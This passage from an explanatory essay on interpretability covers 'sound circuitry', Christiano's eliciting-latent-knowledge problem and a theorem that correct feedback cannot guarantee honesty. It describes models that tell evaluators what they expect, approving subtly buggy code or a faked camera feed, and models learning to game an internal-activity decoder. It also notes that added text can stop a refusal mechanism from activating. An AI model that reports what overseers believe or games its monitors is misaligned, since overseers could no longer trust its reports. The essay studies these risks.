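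Queloz and Beckmann try to specify what would make an unfamiliar method trustworthy. Their central term is sound circuitry. A set of features, links and circuits is sound to the extent that it matches the things and dependencies in the domain that matter for the task, and that its steps make use of this match. The match must not be a coincidence, and it holds for a stated range of cases. In their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if four conditions hold:

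1. Sound circuitry for the task is present somewhere in the model.
2. The case recruits it, meaning that it becomes active. Adding certain text to a dangerous request, for instance, can keep a model's mechanism for refusing from activating.
3. The model applies it correctly. The taxi model had a good map of Manhattan but sometimes lost track of its own position on it.
4. It is in control of the output, so that other mechanisms don't outweigh it. The film classifier fails here when a planted name appears.

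A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether a model lacks a reliable mechanism or has one and fails to use it. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which language models made mistakes in balancing brackets. Strengthening the models' reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so those mechanisms had been active all along, but less reliable ones had overridden them. A model that lacks reliable mechanisms needs more basic training, whereas one that fails to use those it has may only need later training or more room to write out its reasoning.

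In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the same two philosophers had distinguished between grasping concepts, facts and principles. Which of these a model grasps affects how widely its answers can be trusted. Claude 3.5 Haiku's links between preeclampsia and its symptoms represent facts about one disease, so finding them supports trust in similar cases of that disease. Llama's 28 shared neurons add numbers whatever the numbers stand for, so finding them supports trust in sums the model has not seen before, as long as it keeps using those neurons.

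The four conditions don't require a single method. Queloz and Beckmann name two mistakes that come from assuming there is one. One of them, the localisation fallacy, is to find a sound circuit, notice that it is inactive in some other cases, and conclude that the model has no sound method there. That conclusion may be wrong, because networks often have more than one circuit that can do a task. Suppose researchers find that a model works out the total price of museum tickets by counting the visitors and multiplying by the ticket price. If they find no headcount when the question mentions a school party, the model may be pricing pupils and teachers separately, which is just as good.

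The heuristic exclusion fallacy is concluding that a whole method is unsound because it includes a crude rule. Haiku's rough estimate of 36 + 59 would be a poor way to add by itself, but together with the last digit it gives the exact sum. A teacher who sees a pupil add whenever a problem contains the word "more" has good reason to doubt the pupil's understanding, but researchers would need to check what a model's other pathways contribute before drawing the same conclusion about it.

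### Who decides that circuitry is sound?

Someone has to specify which dependencies matter before anyone can check whether a model's circuitry matches them. This is easy for addition or the streets of Manhattan, and for preeclampsia the dependencies are in medical textbooks. But the doctor with the puzzling patient wanted help because nobody knew the relevant dependencies. Queloz and Beckmann's objection to track records therefore also applies to their own account. The doctor would need to know roughly what is wrong with the patient to know that the case falls within the range for which the circuitry is sound.

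If researchers have found that a model diagnoses many known diseases by connecting causes to symptoms, that is still better evidence about how it will diagnose an unknown one than the same number of right answers, which could have come from cues like the actors' names. But this is evidence by analogy, and it doesn't provide the guarantee that the word "sound" suggests.

The interpretation of the circuitry also has to be right. Queloz and Beckmann require it to be "independently warranted". They are right to do so, because Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can find any algorithm in almost any network if they use a sufficiently flexible interpretation.

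Checking a large model is even harder. Queloz and Beckmann accept that nobody can reconstruct one completely, but argue that trusting a model with one kind of task requires evidence only about that task. They treat the findings from small models as proof of what transformers can learn. They also cite work suggesting that larger networks tend to find more general solutions, partly because they have room to learn rare tasks that a smaller network would not learn. Where tools for inspecting a model's internals are lacking, they recommend varying the wording to test whether answers change when the difference should matter and stay the same when it shouldn't.

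The first condition is the easiest to establish, since researchers can look for a map or a diagnosis once. Recruitment, correct application and control can fail on any new input, so a study of sample questions can't show that they hold for every question. Checking is also harder because a model has many parallel routes to an answer. If any of several circuits could be doing the task soundly, finding one of them idle doesn't rule out the others, and the claim that some sound circuit is at work becomes hard to refute. To keep that claim testable, those who make it should have to show which circuitry produced the answers in question.

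### An honest answer or the expected one

The method matters most where people rely on a model for things they can't observe. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the problem in 2021. A powerful model may represent the world differently from us, for example as small moving parts rather than solid objects, or with a different classification of plants. It would then have to translate from its terms into ours to answer a question about trees.

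Suppose a camera films a room and a person asks whether there is a cat in it. A model could reach an answer in two ways:

- **Translation:** recording → what the model infers about the room → the same situation in human terms → answer
- **Prediction:** recording → what a person would infer from it → answer

A model asked whether a cat is present could report what it knows or predict what a person watching the recording would believe. If the recording is genuine, both methods give the right answer. If somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat, a model that has detected the hack and reports what it knows will answer no, while one that predicts the person's belief will answer yes. Training on cases that people can judge rewards both methods equally.

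Christiano worried that training might even favour prediction. Translating between two very different descriptions of the world could be complicated, whereas prediction needs only a model of how people interpret what they see, which may be simpler to learn. He was unsure of this argument and looked for ways round it, such as requiring the translation to be continuous. A hacked recording that happens to look perfect is very similar to one with a visible flaw, so a model that outputs "cat" for the first and "hacked camera" for the second is probably not translating. He couldn't find a way to build this requirement into training.

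He was less worried about things people have no concept of. If a model translated what it had computed for someone who had never heard of bacteria, it would leave out the bacteria and report only that Alice is ill. He tentatively thought that events we don't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we do understand, and a model could report those.

Later in 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu generalised the problem and called it eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to train a model so that its answers reflect the information it holds internally, including information about things its trainers can't observe. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, then held a contest for solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but the problem remained unsolved.

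### Why correct feedback is not enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave the problem a precise form. Let Y be the fact in question, such as whether a piece of code has a bug, and o what the model observes. An answer y is honest if

P<sub>model</sub>(Y = y | o) ≥ P<sub>model</sub>(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′

An honest model reports whatever it considers most likely. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that a program has a bug, the honest answer is that there is a bug, even if there turns out to be none. A truthful answer has to match the facts. Friedl and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions, a capable enough model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore seems like a simple way to make a model honest.

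In their example of how this can fail, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a model learns to give the same labels. Suppose there are 1,000 pieces and the engineer wrongly approves 20 of them, all with the same kind of subtle bug. A model that always reports the bug will match 980 of the labels, while one that predicts the engineer's labels will match all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that when the feedback contains learnable mistakes, every model that performs optimally predicts the evaluator.

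Now suppose the engineer makes no mistakes in training. Both models agree with all 1,000 labels, and they differ only later, on code with bugs that the engineer would miss:

| Code | Engineer would judge | Honest model | Model that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Bug too subtle for the engineer | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

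The main theorem implies that if the evaluator would err in some situation outside training, a training procedure that does not distinguish between models that do equally well in training may produce the predictor. In Pylyshyn's terms, the two models are weakly equivalent on the training questions, but they are not guaranteed to be weakly equivalent on any others.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show how likely honesty is. Real training procedures favour some solutions over others, for example some kinds of simple solution, and this could make honesty more or less likely. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the people divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the mismatch that Christiano began with. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that corresponds to nothing in one's own picture of the world, but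 they offer no solution.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is one practical attempt. During training, the model learns which answers evaluators of varying quality would reward. Developers then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, hoping it will use the information it has learned. This gives the model some incentive to distinguish the truth from one person's opinion of it. But training still only covers evaluators up to a certain quality, and the model could extend the pattern to a slightly better engineer who also misses the subtle bug. Since the training depends only on answers, the theorem seems to apply.

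The other approach is to examine the model's internal workings. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because training that used them would no longer depend only on behaviour. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude has a small collection of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that can be active even when Claude isn't saying that word. Researchers could check whether a pattern linked to "bug" is active when Claude's written answer is "correct".

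However, a direction or pattern that researchers identify from examples is as ambiguous as the answers. If they look for activity that separates correct code from faulty code, and the engineer is right about every example, they may find the model's prediction of the engineer's judgment instead. They need test cases where the engineer is wrong and someone else knows the truth, such as code with bugs that a better programmer planted and the engineer missed.

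Methods that put internal activity into words bring further risks. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's work, reports that the decoded text varies with the layer examined. It also raises the concern that rewarding a model for harmless-looking decoded text would teach it to produce whatever activity decodes as harmless. The model could learn to predict the decoder's output, as it could any other evaluator's judgments. Such tools are therefore safer for checking a model than for training it.

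### Harmless, useful and risky differences

A difference in method is harmless if it can't change an answer that anyone will use. This is true when people check every answer, as with the proofs in Lean, or have tested every possible question. It makes no practical difference whether a network that gets every modular sum right uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, unless someone plans to train it further.

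Some differences from human methods help. In GPT-2, when researchers suppress one of the attention heads that copy the right name in the sentence about John and Mary, later heads partly take over. Unfamiliar methods are also useful for checking people's work. If an engineer misses 10 bugs in every 100 and a model independently misses 10, only about one will get past both, compared with all 10 if the model makes the same mistakes as the engineer. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore prefer an accurate model that works differently from people, although this difference would make the model's failures harder for the engineer to anticipate.

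The risky differences are those that affect answers nobody checks, in cases that look ordinary to a person. Someone reading a favourable film review has no reason to suspect that one actor's name will reverse the label, and code with a subtle bug looks correct to the engineer. Knowing the method can make such failures predictable. A teacher would expect a pupil to slip on sums with many carries, and would consider sums that just miss a carry easy. Someone who knows that Qwen seems to estimate its carries would instead check the sums that just miss one, such as those in which the next two columns add up to 9 and 8.
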